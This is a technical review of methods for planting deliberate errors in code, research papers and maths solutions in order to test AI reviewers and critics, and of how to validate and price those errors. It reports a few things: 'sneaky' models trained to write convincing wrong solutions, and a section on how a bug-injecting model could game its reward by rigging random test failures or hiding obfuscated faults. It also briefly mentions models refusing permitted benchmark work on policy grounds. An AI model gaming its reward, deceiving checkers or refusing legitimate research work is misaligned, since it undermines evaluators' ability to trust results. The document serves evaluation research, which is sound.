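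In one of the paper's datasets, the average T is 0.52. At that value, a bid originally doubled the score from 0.26 to 0.52. After the change, a bid raises the score only to 0.36. The paper still reports that the conspirators got up to 30 per cent of the papers they wanted. According to Gemini's explanation, bids with such a small effect could not support that result.

This flaw is much more interesting than a changed digit, but it is also easier to dispute. A fixed bonus is reasonable in itself and is an error here only because it doesn't match the reported results. A reader would need to know how close the competing scores were to be sure of the mismatch. Ebadian and colleagues' validators rejected some planted flaws on similar grounds.

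The researchers then removed unsuitable errors. A fresh copy of the planting model first checked that the new text introduced an error, and that it did not disclose the error or merely point out an existing weakness. Another copy judged whether the error was too easy to find. The researchers inserted the remaining errors into the papers, told a further copy that someone had broken a claim, and discarded every error it could locate. These checks for easy errors removed most of the attempts, including over 90 per cent of GPT-5's. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, provided the altered file still produced a readable document. This left 448 errors by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5.

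Five models then searched the papers, each listing up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, identifying 9.0 per cent of the errors with its first choice and 39.1 per cent anywhere in its list. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

The 39.1 per cent also measures locating errors, not explaining them. Grok 4 received credit for the altered formula because the sixth passage it returned overlapped with the changed sentence, even though a second judge, also a language model, did not accept the answer. The catch rate could therefore be lower if a catch also required explaining the error.

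All five models found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT-5 may have written harder errors, or it may have been better at finding and removing its own easy ones. The researchers leave both explanations open. In either case, the instruction to be subtle was not enough by itself, because most of the errors GPT-5 wrote failed the checks for easiness even though the prompt specified graduate-level difficulty.

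### Refusals, giveaway comments and bugs that aren't there

*FLAWS* reports that models with stricter safety rules occasionally refused to write false scientific content, citing policy, even though its prompt opens by explaining that the errors are for a research benchmark. The researchers discarded the refused cases and still got at least one error from each model for all 623 papers. Occasional refusals matter little if they occur at random. But if a model refuses mostly on certain subjects, such as medicine or computer security, the collection will have too few flaws in those subjects, so it is worth counting refusals by topic.

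Models that do cooperate may give the flaw away. Yang and colleagues observed that a model tends to point out the bug in a code comment unless the prompt forbids it. Wei and colleagues also forbid such comments, and they forbid the model from keeping the correct code as a comment beside the faulty version or disabling a test by commenting it out. It is better to have the model explain the flaw in a separate part of its answer, as in LM Modify and *FLAWS*. The experimenter can then use the explanation as a draft of the record, while the reviewer sees only the altered work.

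That draft may describe a bug that does not exist. In the bill-splitting function, a model could write that the loop now starts in the wrong place, then replace `range(people)` with `range(0, people)`, which does the same thing. LM Modify makes this error easier to make because the model writes the explanation before the code.

Running the tests catches many such cases, but Yang and colleagues note that an attempted bug may break no test either because the change did no relevant harm or because the tests don't cover that part of the program. They discard the attempt in both cases. This loses some real bugs, including some that would be valuable in a review test because the existing tests miss them.

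Granger and colleagues checked only that their altered programs had valid syntax and would compile. They warn that this does not guarantee a plausible bug or a program that runs correctly, so some of the 8,808 labels may describe harmless changes. Their contest problems come with test cases, which could resolve many of the doubtful labels. A failed test is good evidence of a planted bug in a corrected program, but much weaker evidence in a program that was already faulty, because the contestant's own mistake may have caused the failure.

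A research paper has no tests to run, so *FLAWS* had fresh copies of the planting models check whether each change was a real error. They approved about 99 per cent. This is weak evidence, because a model that wrongly judges a change to be an error when planting it may make the same mistake when checking it. *FLAWS* also had people with graduate training in machine learning examine 58 of the errors, and these reviewers accepted 57. The one they rejected could not be identified from the paper alone, although the prompt had explicitly required that it be detectable.

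## Training a model to produce flaws of a chosen difficulty

A prompted model does not learn from how its flaws turn out. If they are too easy, an experimenter can reword the instructions or discard the easy ones, as *FLAWS* did, but the model will write the next batch in much the same way. In training, another model tries to find or repair each flaw, and the model that planted it receives a reward that depends on the result. In principle, the experimenter can then set the difficulty of the flaws by choosing the reward.

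### One model that plants bugs and repairs them

Wei and colleagues compared their three prompts in a system of this kind, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), which they built at Meta. The model plants a bug as the *injector*. If the bug passes a series of automatic checks, the same model tries to repair it as the *solver*, typically in eight separate attempts. SSR first erases the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. The solver does receive the tests that the injector removed or weakened, which specify what the program should do.

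Each attempt earns the solver +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s for any other s

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the injector earns 0.55 for a bug that the solver repairs in two of eight attempts and −0.35 for one that it repairs in six. Harder bugs lower the solver's reward but raise the injector's, as long as the solver can still repair them in some attempts.

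SSR also makes new bugs from failed repairs, using the solver's edited version of the program as the starting point for another repair task. Wei and colleagues added these because many of the injector's bugs consist of missing code, which gives the solver little practice in edits other than rebuilding. A failed repair contains the sort of mistake a programmer makes while trying to fix something. They use only one round, since further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. Such a program is awkward to use in a review test because it may contain both a natural error and what is left of the planted one. The injector's record describes only the planted bug, so someone would have to work out what is wrong with the program now.

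### The difficulty that the reward favours

The reward rises as s falls towards 0, then drops sharply at 0. The solver makes only a handful of attempts at each bug, so if it can almost never repair a bug, all of its attempts will probably fail and the bug will earn the reduced reward for s = 0.

Suppose that each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p. On average, s equals p, so the formula for intermediate solve rates would give an average reward of 1 − (1 + α)p. It already gives the right value, −α, when every attempt succeeds. When every attempt fails, it would give 1 but the injector actually gets −α, which is lower by 1 + α. This happens with probability (1 − p)^G. The expected reward for a valid bug is therefore:

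expected reward = 1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)^G

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so the best value of p for the injector is:

p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

This is about 0.26 for eight attempts and 0.11 for 32. Wei and colleagues write the expected reward as a general sum over the possible numbers of successes, without giving this solution. They plot the expected reward for eight attempts and put the maximum at around 0.2.

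| True chance of repair, p | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Injector's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.35 | 3% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | almost 0 | −0.35 |

The penalty α does not appear in the formula for the best p, so changing it does not move the target. It changes how heavily an impossible bug is penalized compared with an invalid one. In SSR, the target depends on the number of attempts, which researchers usually choose based on cost.

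An experimenter who wants a particular difficulty can use a different reward. Wei and colleagues consider s^a(1 − s)^b, which peaks near p = a/(a + b) when there are many attempts. With a = b = 1, the expected reward is proportional to p(1 − p), so it peaks at exactly p = 1/2 for any number of attempts above one. To target a reviewer's catch rate instead, the experimenter would let s be the share of reviews that identify the flaw.

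### Paying for difficulty made little difference

Wei and colleagues tested whether including the solve rate in the injector's reward helped. They trained another version in which the injector earned +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that failed, regardless of how the solver did. On the same real repair tasks used in the prompt comparison, the model trained with the solve-rate reward had only a "slight and largely negligible advantage".

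They suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. The injector has to work out from a single number which features of a complicated bug made the repair hard. One attempt can also change the reward sharply, since the injector earns 0.78 if one of eight attempts succeeds and −0.8 if none do. For a bug at the ideal difficulty, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.44. Making a bug that the solver repairs half the time instead lowers the average reward by only 0.28, so the injector needs many examples to learn even this fairly large difference in difficulty.

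Their other suggestion is that real collections of bugs also include some that are too easy or too hard for the solver, and that these make training less efficient without doing harm. If so, the solver could learn equally well from two quite different mixtures of bugs. The experiment compared how well the trained models repaired real software, which doesn't directly test how close the injector came to its target. It leaves open whether a reward can control difficulty, but gives little reason to assume that it does.

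*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem of small samples in a similar system. In a preliminary test with four repair attempts per bug, the solver failed every time on 47 of 63 bugs, succeeded every time on three, and had mixed results on only 13. SSR's reward would give the same −0.8 to all 50 bugs without mixed results, including any that were close to the right difficulty.

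They also had a stronger model, the *teacher*, attempt the bugs. It repaired 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts, so those 17 were hard for the solver but not impossible. Their injector earns a reward if the solver fails every time and the teacher succeeds at least twice, or if the solver has mixed results and the teacher does better. An experimenter could similarly use a stronger reviewer to keep hard flaws that would otherwise look impossible.

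After training, Liang and colleagues' solver repaired 31.7 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. Their rerun of SSR repaired 29.1 per cent, and a version of SSR that also learned from the teacher's repairs reached 29.9 per cent. The comparison with that version is the fairest, but the two systems differed in both the injector's reward and how they chose the solver's practice tasks, so the 1.8-point gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the result of one attempt can decide whether a bug counts as useful.

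### Hitting the target without making useful bugs

Even with better estimates of difficulty, a very capable injector could in theory earn the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing useful. Wei and colleagues describe two strategies that would have this result.

In the first strategy, the injector sets the solve rate itself. If it can write the tests, it can write one that passes at random 26 per cent of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, it can write a test that calculates a number from the text of the repaired program and uses it to decide the result, so that different repairs pass or fail more or less arbitrarily. If the rules forbid changes to the tests, it can hide the random failure in the program and scramble the code enough that the solver can't find it. The solver then has no way to improve. Wei and colleagues think this is hard to prevent when an injector can write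 any program, although a model without information about how the game works may never arrive at the strategy.

A collection of such bugs would have exactly the intended solve rate, but the rate would reflect chance rather than how hard the code is to understand. It would be a warning sign if a much stronger reviewer with more time found a flaw no more often than a weak one did.

In the second strategy, which they call tunnel vision, the injector finds one feature that controls difficulty and adjusts only that. Their example is long multiplication. As the solver gets better, the injector makes the numbers longer, and the solver never practises anything else. In software, the injector could keep hiding the same type of bug in more and more convoluted code. It could also combine several moderately hard problems. If the solver repairs each of two unrelated bugs half the time, it repairs both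 a quarter of the time, which is close to SSR's target. Every bug would be real and suitably difficult, but a reviewer's catch rate on them would be almost useless for predicting their catch rate on other types of error.

Wei and colleagues recommend basing the bugs on a large and varied collection of real projects and stopping training well before the injector settles on either strategy. With limited training, the injector can still learn to pass the automatic checks and judge difficulty somewhat better, while mostly following its original instructions. They also advise against using this kind of game to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to current human writing, because nothing in a game played only between models keeps their writing close to how people write. The same concern would apply to a planter trained at length to put errors into research papers.

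Other researchers build some of this restraint into the training. A common method is to subtract from the planter's reward a penalty that grows as its output departs from what the untrained model would have written. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines such a penalty with a bonus for less predictable output. When the bonus was removed, the accuracy of a model that used the resulting checker to solve mathematics problems fell from 85.2 to 80.9 per cent. This supports keeping the bonus, but it doesn't measure how varied the errors were.

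### Training an error-writer against a checker

SSR's solver is told that there is a bug and has to repair it. In other systems, the planter's opponent only has to judge whether work is correct, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The main examples of these systems come from mathematics.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school problems in two roles. It earned a reward for convincing solutions that were correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, judged how convincing each solution was, and the researchers checked correctness against known answers. In each new round, they trained the verifier on solutions, including those from previous rounds, then trained the solution-writer against it.

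Kirchner and colleagues wanted to make correct solutions easier to check, but their training also produced a planter whose errors became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a small flaw such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. People checking the solutions under time pressure also became less accurate from round to round, which is a promising sign that flaws trained against a small model can become harder for people too. However, people's accuracy remained fairly high, and Kirchner and colleagues say that this was a pilot study with design flaws.

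The sneaky model writes a whole solution, so there is no clean copy and no record of where the error is. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having the planter rewrite one correct step of an existing solution. They trained two copies of a small language model, one as the planter and the other as the critic. The planter chooses one of five preset error types, then changes the step to fit that type.

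To check that the new step is an error, Chen and colleagues have a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accept the error if the model reaches the right answer at least 75 per cent of the time from the original and never from the altered version. Nobody has to read the step, but the test measures whether the step keeps the model from reaching the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. The test could accept a true statement that leads the model to try an approach that fails, and it would reject a real error that the model sometimes corrects.

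The planter earns +1 if the error passes this check and the critic misses it, and −1 otherwise. Over two rounds of training, the share of its attempts that passed rose from 21.5 to 33.6 per cent. When Chen and colleagues trained a planter without using failed attempts as negative examples, so that it learned only from whether the critic caught its valid errors, its share of valid errors fell to 12.1 per cent. In SSR, a reward for validity alone did almost as well as the full reward. The two experiments measured different things, but both suggest that an experimenter should get the reward for validity right before refining the reward for difficulty.

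Juneja and colleagues give their planter +1 for an error that the checker misses, 0 for one that it catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. In their dice-rolling example, the planter at first miscounts the odd faces. Midway through training, it misreads the rules of the problem, and later it takes a simple average of probabilities that it should have weighted. To decide whether a step is wrong, they automatically compare its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. This could mislabel an unusual but correct step as an error.

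The strength of the planter's opponent also matters. After one round, Chen and colleagues' planter got only 13.2 per cent of its valid errors past the newly trained critic. When they trained the critic further on these one-sided games, its accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solution steps that people have marked right or wrong, fell from 76.8 to 72.0 per cent. They then matched the planter with the original, weaker critic, which missed 32.5 per cent of its errors. Training on those games raised the score to 77.7 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the size of the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was extremely small, while a verifier as large as the solution-writer did not become harder to fool in later rounds. They could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

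The improvement on ProcessBench, from 70.8 per cent before the games to 77.7 after them, is evidence that practice on planted errors helps with errors that nobody planted. The results on DeltaBench, another human-marked collection, are mixed. The critic's average score rose from 54.9 to 60.5 per cent because it accepted many more of the correct steps, but the share of faulty steps it recognised fell from 64.0 to 52.8 per cent. That would make it a worse reviewer if its main job were to find serious faults.

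### What a reviewer test needs instead

All these systems use flaws as practice material or to make good solutions clearer, so their designers can tolerate problems that would spoil a test. An impossible bug wastes some of the solver's time in training, but in a test it lowers every reviewer's catch rate. Difficulty also shifts during training. A bug that the solver repairs a quarter of the time today may be easy for it a week later. That is fine when the injector keeps making new bugs, but not when two reviewers have to take the same test.

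SSR's solve rate is also the wrong measure for a review test, because it favours bugs that are hard to repair, whether or not they are hard to notice. Training against a checker deals with this problem but, like the adversarial collection for CriticGPT, tailors the flaws to one checker. *ATGen* (2025), on training a model to write software tests, warns that bugs written to escape the current tests may be artificial. A model trained on them could get better at finding artificial flaws but no better at finding realistic ones. In a test, the checker used for training would also score badly by design, so comparing it with another reviewer would be unfair.

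An experimenter using a trained planter should therefore train it against a stand-in reviewer, stop the training, and have it produce a fixed set of flaws. Reviewers who took no part in the training can then measure how difficult those flaws are. Given SSR's results, it is worth first trying a planter trained only to produce valid flaws, and keeping the flaws that have the right difficulty. If there are enough of them, training for difficulty is unnecessary.

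## Checking that a planted flaw is real and leaves no trace of planting

A planted flaw, whether written by a person or a language model, should pass four checks before it goes into a test. The change must make the work wrong, the record must describe the error correctly, the work should contain no other serious error, and nothing except the error itself should give the flaw away. It makes sense to run the checks in this order because an accurate record of a harmless change is useless.

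### Showing that a change to code does harm

For code, experimenters usually keep a change only if it makes a passing test fail, so they have to run the tests on the original first. A test that already fails can't show whether the change broke anything, and neither can a *flaky* test, which passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. SSR prompts the injector to leave out tests that fail on the original program. Running the remaining tests several times would also expose those that passed by luck.

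SSR has the most detailed set of checks. With each bug, the injector submits a script that runs the tests and another that reads the results. Wei and colleagues accept the bug only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The test files it names existed in the original project and include every test file that the injector weakened.
- The second script reliably reports whether each test passed.
- A minimum number of tests pass on the original program.
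- The bug changes a minimum number of program files.
- A minimum number of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of those failures disappear when the injector's weakened tests replace the originals.
- Every changed file contributes to the failures.

The last condition uses what Wei and colleagues call *inverse mutation testing*, which restores parts of a broken program, whereas ordinary mutation testing breaks a working one. SSR first records which tests fail with the whole bug in place. Then, for each changed file, it restores the original version of that file alone and reruns the full tests. If at least one failing test now passes, the file is part of the bug; otherwise, SSR rejects the bug.

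Suppose an injector breaks the bill-splitting function in one file and the receipt code in another, then rewords a harmless message in a third. SSR rejects the bug because restoring the third file repairs nothing. The same check is useful for a review test, because nobody should lose marks for failing to report a harmless change.

The method accepts a harmless edit if it shares a file with a harmful one, though an experimenter could prevent this by restoring one edit at a time. The method can also reject a real bug. If errors in two files would each break the same test on their own, restoring either file leaves that test failing, and both files may look irrelevant. Introducing each error alone would show that both are real.

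A change that breaks no test is harder to judge, because the changed program may be equivalent to the original. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that between 4 and 39 per cent of mutants in real software are equivalent. Language models are poor at identifying them. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) describes a manual check of 122 mutants that models had called equivalent and no model-written test had killed. Simple tests could kill 98 of them. Among another 43 mutants that the models had not called equivalent, four were equivalent.

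A better solution is to write a new test for the change. If the test passes on the original and fails on the altered program, the two are not equivalent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which engineers review only the tests produced from mutants, so they never see an equivalent mutant. The system also uses a model to check for equivalence, but only to save computing time. A new test can also confirm real bugs that the existing tests miss. Yang and colleagues had to discard such bugs.

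### When the test itself is wrong

A failing test shows that the program behaves differently, but the difference may not be an error. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found this problem in a collection of 120 pairs of circuit designs. Each pair has a written specification, a correct module and a buggy one. Most of the bugs were natural errors by language models, and engineers planted the rest by hand. Mahmud confirmed all the bugs by checking that the correct module passed a simulated test and the buggy one failed it. Twelve language models then reviewed the modules one at a time and judged whether each met its specification.

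Ten of the bugs came from a model *fine-tuned* (given extra training) to generate them. Most reviewers missed 30 to 50 per cent of these, which looked like a blind spot for that model's mistakes.

Mahmud then audited the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether a module is right. He examined modules that had failed only a few comparisons with the correct version, and code features that the simulator might mishandle. In six of the 120 pairs, the "buggy" module did the same job as the correct one. Three of the six came from the fine-tuned generator. Their logic was identical to the correct version's, but an explicit delay made their output arrive too late for the simulated test. The other three failed because of how the simulation started. One of these copies its input to its output. It differed from the correct version in 2 of 100 comparisons because the simulator skipped the first update,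 and all twelve reviewers rightly judged it correct.

Removing the six pairs halved the number of missed bugs:

| Reviewer | Bugs missed, all 120 pairs | Bugs missed, remaining 114 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 118 of 1,440 (8.2%) | 59 of 1,368 (4.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.2% | 26.3% |

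Nine of the twelve models caught all seven of the fine-tuned generator's remaining bugs. Mahmud attributes all the apparent misses to the three modules with delays. Those modules account for only three of the ten bugs, so they can't fully explain the results of any model that missed more than 30 per cent, but they do account for most of the supposed blind spot.

The faulty items distorted the scores of good reviewers most. Five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's six apparent misses were correct judgements, compared with five of Llama's 35. In 13 of 72 cases, a model also received credit for a catch when it wrongly called one of the six equivalent modules buggy. Ten of those 13 reviews gave a false technical claim as the reason.

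Mahmud did the audit after the models had finished their reviews and concentrated on suspicious failures. He acknowledges that a formal proof of equivalence would cover inputs that the simulated tests leave out.

### Why bad items collect among the misses

Suppose a test has 1,000 planted flaws, but 100 of them are not real flaws and reviewers never report them. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the 900 real flaws, which is 720, and miss the other 180. The 100 false flaws are also counted as misses, so the measured catch rate is 72 per cent instead of 80, and about 36 per cent of the 280 recorded misses are not real misses.

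If b is the share of bad items and c is the catch rate on real flaws:

share of misses that are bad items = b ÷ (b + (1 − b)(1 − c))

With the same 10 per cent of bad items, the share of missed items that are bad is 18 per cent for a reviewer that catches half the real flaws and 69 per cent for one that catches 95 per cent. An answer key good enough for testing weak reviewers may therefore be useless for studying the mistakes of strong ones. In Mahmud's collection, 5 per cent of the buggy modules were bad items and the models caught 95.7 per cent of the real bugs. The formula gives a share of 55 per cent, but the actual share was 50 per cent because the models reported some of the bad items.

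Selecting the hardest flaws makes this much worse. Suppose the experimenter keeps only the flaws that three reviewers all miss. If each reviewer independently misses 20 per cent of the real flaws, only about seven of the 900 survive, along with all 100 bad items, so 93 per cent of the items kept are mistakes in the answer key. Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so more of the real ones would survive, but bad items would still be heavily over-represented. Adversarial collection carries the same risk because it also keeps flaws that a reviewer has missed.

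The experimenter should therefore check validity again after selecting for difficulty. This second check should include some of the flaws that reviewers caught, and the checkers should not know which those were. Otherwise, they may be more willing to reject a flaw as invalid if reviewers missed it, which would inflate the catch rate.

### Confirming an error in prose or analysis

Programs can do only part of this checking for prose. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors into astrophysics and machine-learning papers. They accepted an edit only if it passed a mechanical validator, and otherwise tried again with the same type of error. A program can confirm that an edit changed the intended passage, but it usually can't determine whether a statistical argument still holds.

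Flaws in data analyses are somewhat easier to check, because the experimenter can run the analysis with and without the change. If removing the latitude term from Alexander's earthquake model changes the estimates, the paper's description of the model is wrong in a way that affects its results. For most other claims, the experimenter needs an independent expert.

An expert who already knows that a passage contains a planted error may agree too readily. It is better to show the expert the original and altered versions in random order, without labels, and ask which is worse and why. The expert can then read the record of the planted flaw and say whether it describes the problem they found. Some pairs should differ only by a harmless edit. If an expert reports serious errors in those pairs too, their confirmation of a planted flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is real.

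Even a careful expert can wrongly reject a very subtle flaw or share the planter's mistaken belief. A second expert helps catch wrong rejections. To guard against shared mistakes, the planter's record should cite independent evidence, such as a textbook or a calculation that anyone can repeat. If two experts still disagree after reading the record, it is safest to leave the item out, even though this probably removes some real flaws.

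To save money, experimenters often check only a sample. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of how language models judge summaries, the researchers had GPT-4o insert errors and then inspected 20 pairs of original and altered summaries for each type of error. They checked that the model had changed something, that the record marked the right words and that the error was of the stated type. For most types, 19 or 20 pairs passed. Most failures were summaries that GPT-4o had returned unchanged, and a simple program removed these from the full collection.

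Even if 14 per cent of the edits were bad, a sample of 20 would contain no bad ones about 5 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the 57 valid errors out of 58 in *FLAWS* are compatible with up to about 8 per cent of the collection being invalid. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) took the more laborious approach of comparing every altered answer with the original and sorting it as valid, invalid or not deserving a lower score.

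### Checking the record

The record of a planted flaw needs its own check, even when the flaw is certainly real. Someone with only the altered work and the record should be able to find, explain and undo the error. For code, the repaired program should pass all the original tests.

A model's explanation of a flaw it planted needs particularly careful checking, because a reviewer who describes the flaw correctly could still lose credit if the recorded explanation is wrong. Wei and colleagues asked their model to describe its bugs in ordinary language, as a user reporting a problem would, but the descriptions tended to copy the test changes, contradict themselves or follow the same pattern. The researchers partly blame the limited language ability of their 32-billion-parameter model, so newer models may do better.

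The record should also state in advance how the edit ought to affect a reviewer's verdict. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models that act as judges, requires this for each type of edit, along with the conditions in which the edit applies and the validation it needs. Stating the effect in advance makes it harder for an experimenter to decide after seeing the results that a missed flaw was harmless.

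### Reviewing the supposedly clean work

The work that receives the flaw may already contain serious natural errors, which can distract reviewers from the planted one.

One person's approval is not enough to rule this out. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the criticism in front of them, and in 24 per cent of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6 per cent of the time. These results show that a second reader can find serious faults in work that a first reader thought perfect, and that a model's criticisms are a good guide to where to look. The two figures are not a fair measure of how much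 CriticGPT helped, because the 24 per cent comes from answers in which it had already found something to criticise.

Reference solutions in published collections can also be wrong. Mahmud rejected 17 of the 89 debugging tasks from one source because the specification conflicted with the supposedly correct module. His checks missed a similar conflict in another source, where a module contradicted a table in the specification. All twelve models correctly rejected that module, but the benchmark counted twelve false rejections because the module had passed its simulated test.

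An experimenter would naturally fix errors already in the work before planting anything, but should at least list any they can't fix. Someone who did not produce the work should do the second review, using a language model's criticisms as leads to investigate. After the test, any complaint that several reviewers make about the clean copy is worth checking.

The number of flaws planted in each copy matters too. For most papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* divided 12 errors among three copies, with four errors of different types in each, and kept a fourth copy clean. The paper describes this as closer to the density of errors in a typical paper.

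### Traces of planting

A *trace* is anything other than the error itself that shows where someone planted it. The most obvious trace is a comment that names the bug, so several planting prompts forbid such comments. A trace in the correct version is just as harmful. Mahmud removed two items because comments marked the reference code as correct, and six more because the specification contained hints. He also hid file names from the reviewers.

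Other traces are less obvious. A planter may use different spacing or variable names from the rest of the program. Running the original and altered versions through the same formatting tool removes some of these differences. SSR's deleted tests could also give a bug away if the broken function is the only one in its file without a test. If a planter favours certain places, a reviewer who sees many items can learn to look there first.

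In prose, the planter's phrasing can be a trace. If a model rewrites one sentence in a paper written by people, that sentence may be smoother or more heavily qualified than those around it. *Beyond Scores* reports that human readers checked its altered summaries and found them fluent and plausible. This check is sensible, but a model reviewer may respond to patterns that a human reader does not notice.

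To look for traces systematically, McAleese and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on pairs of good and bad code to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. On a balanced test, small models were poor at telling edited from unedited code, and performance improved smoothly with size. This is good evidence against crude traces, since even a small model should learn to detect a comment that gives away the edit. The larger models' success is harder to interpret, because they may have detected the bugs rather than traces of tampering.

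The researchers then took the 10 per cent of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54 per cent of these. The researchers concluded that training a classifier does not bring out all the information a model has about a bug. The result is also mildly reassuring about traces, because the critics could not have been relying only on clues that the classifier had learned, since those clues led to the wrong answer in these cases. But without a comparable catch rate for the other cases, we can't tell whether traces made some bugs easier to catch.

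### Harmless edits as controls

Control copies with harmless edits can help distinguish reactions to errors from reactions to editing. The same planter should make these edits, following the same instructions about length, location and style. In the bill-splitting function, changing `range(people)` to `range(0, people)` would be a suitable harmless edit.

Suppose a reviewer answers "flawed" for 15 per cent of untouched copies, 40 per cent of copies with harmless edits and 70 per cent of copies with planted flaws. The first 25-point rise is a response to the editing, so only the remaining 30 points are a response to the errors. With untouched controls alone, all 55 points would have been attributed to the errors. If a classifier can distinguish the harmlessly edited copies from the untouched ones, the planter is leaving traces.

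Harmless edits used as controls also need to be checked, because if one contains an accidental error, a correct report of that error will be counted as a false alarm. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* includes 516 edits that its researchers judged should not lower the score. Failed attempts to plant a flaw can also serve as controls once an expert or a thorough set of tests has confirmed that they do no damage.

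To show that reviewers treat harmless control edits like untouched work, an experimenter has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, since the sample may be too small to reveal one. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) uses two one-sided tests for edits that should leave a score unchanged. The experimenter sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then runs one test to rule out a larger rise and another to rule out a larger fall. The margin has to be smaller than the effect expected from a real flaw, which can be tiny. In that study, altering papers to weaken their soundness lowered a model's overall rating by an average of only 0.07 on a ten-point scale.

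## What a usable flaw costs

The price of one attempt at a flaw is a poor guide to what the finished flaws will cost, because the experimenter also pays for failed attempts and for the checks that identify them. If an attempt costs a to write and c to check, and the yield is y, then:

cost per usable flaw = (a + c) ÷ y

Suppose one planter costs 2 cents an attempt and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while another costs 10 cents and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If each check costs 5 cents, a usable flaw costs 70 cents from the first planter and about 19 cents from the second. Success rates as low as the first planter's do occur. In *FLAWS*, over 90 per cent of GPT-5's attempts failed the checks for easy errors.

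Many experimenters run a cheap automatic check on every attempt and send only the survivors to an expert. If the automatic check costs c₁ and passes a share y₁, and the expert costs c₂ and accepts a share y₂ of what is left, the formula becomes:

cost per usable flaw = ((a + c₁) ÷ y₁ + c₂) ÷ y₂

The expert never sees the attempts that fail in the first stage, so that stage's low yield doesn't multiply the cost of expert review. This makes a good automatic check valuable even when the attempts are nearly free.

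### Prices for bugs in code

Yang and colleagues give the average cost of an attempt for each of their methods in 2025, along with the share of attempts that broke at least one test. Dividing one by the other gives the cost per usable bug, before the cost of running the tests:

| Method | Cost of an attempt | Yield | Cost per usable bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request (LM Modify) | 0.38 cents | 56.0% | 0.7 cents |
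| Rewrite from a description (LM Rewrite) | 3.93 cents | 35.0% | 11 cents |
| Reversed past change (PR Mirror) | 5.53 cents | 33.8% | 16 cents |
| Fixed rules | 0 | 40.2% | 0 |

Reversing a past change costs about 15 times as much per attempt as a direct request, because the model has to write out whole files. The ratio rises to 24 per usable bug because a smaller share of attempts produces one. Multiplying the last column by the number of bugs of each kind gives a total of about $970, close to the $1,000 that the researchers report spending on bugs.

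They also made bugs by combining two or more that had each already made a test fail. These have a yield of 96.9 per cent and a listed cost of zero, but both figures leave out the failed attempts and model fees that went into making the earlier bugs.

The table leaves out several costs, including that of getting each project and its tests running before any bugs were planted. The researchers paid $160 for an AI agent to install the projects, and one researcher spent about 20 hours on the collection, mostly checking the agent's installation instructions. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that labour cost $1,000, as much as all the model-written bugs cost. Spread over 50,137 bugs, the labour adds only 2 cents to each. An experimenter who wanted just 200 bugs from the same 128 projects would pay nearly $6 per bug for installation and labour, so a small collection should probably draw on fewer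 projects, though its bugs would be somewhat less varied.

Running the tests also costs money. Yang and colleagues stopped any test run after two minutes, which would cost a third of a cent on a machine that rents for 10 cents an hour (another assumption). Adding that to every attempt would raise the cost of a directly requested bug from 0.7 to 1.3 cents, and that of a reversed change from 16 to 17 cents. Leaving out the cost of tests therefore understates the cost of the cheapest method by the largest proportion.

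### Whether the cheapest bugs are worth having

The directly requested bugs were poor value for training a model to repair software. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to repair 1,000 bugs of each kind, then trained a smaller model on 507 successful repairs from each set. The model trained on directly requested bugs did worst, solving 5.7 per cent of real repair tasks. The one trained on bugs made by fixed rules, which incur no model fees, solved 8.6 per cent. That is within the margin of error of the results for rewrites and reversed changes, so this experiment gives no clear reason to pay for either instead of using rules.

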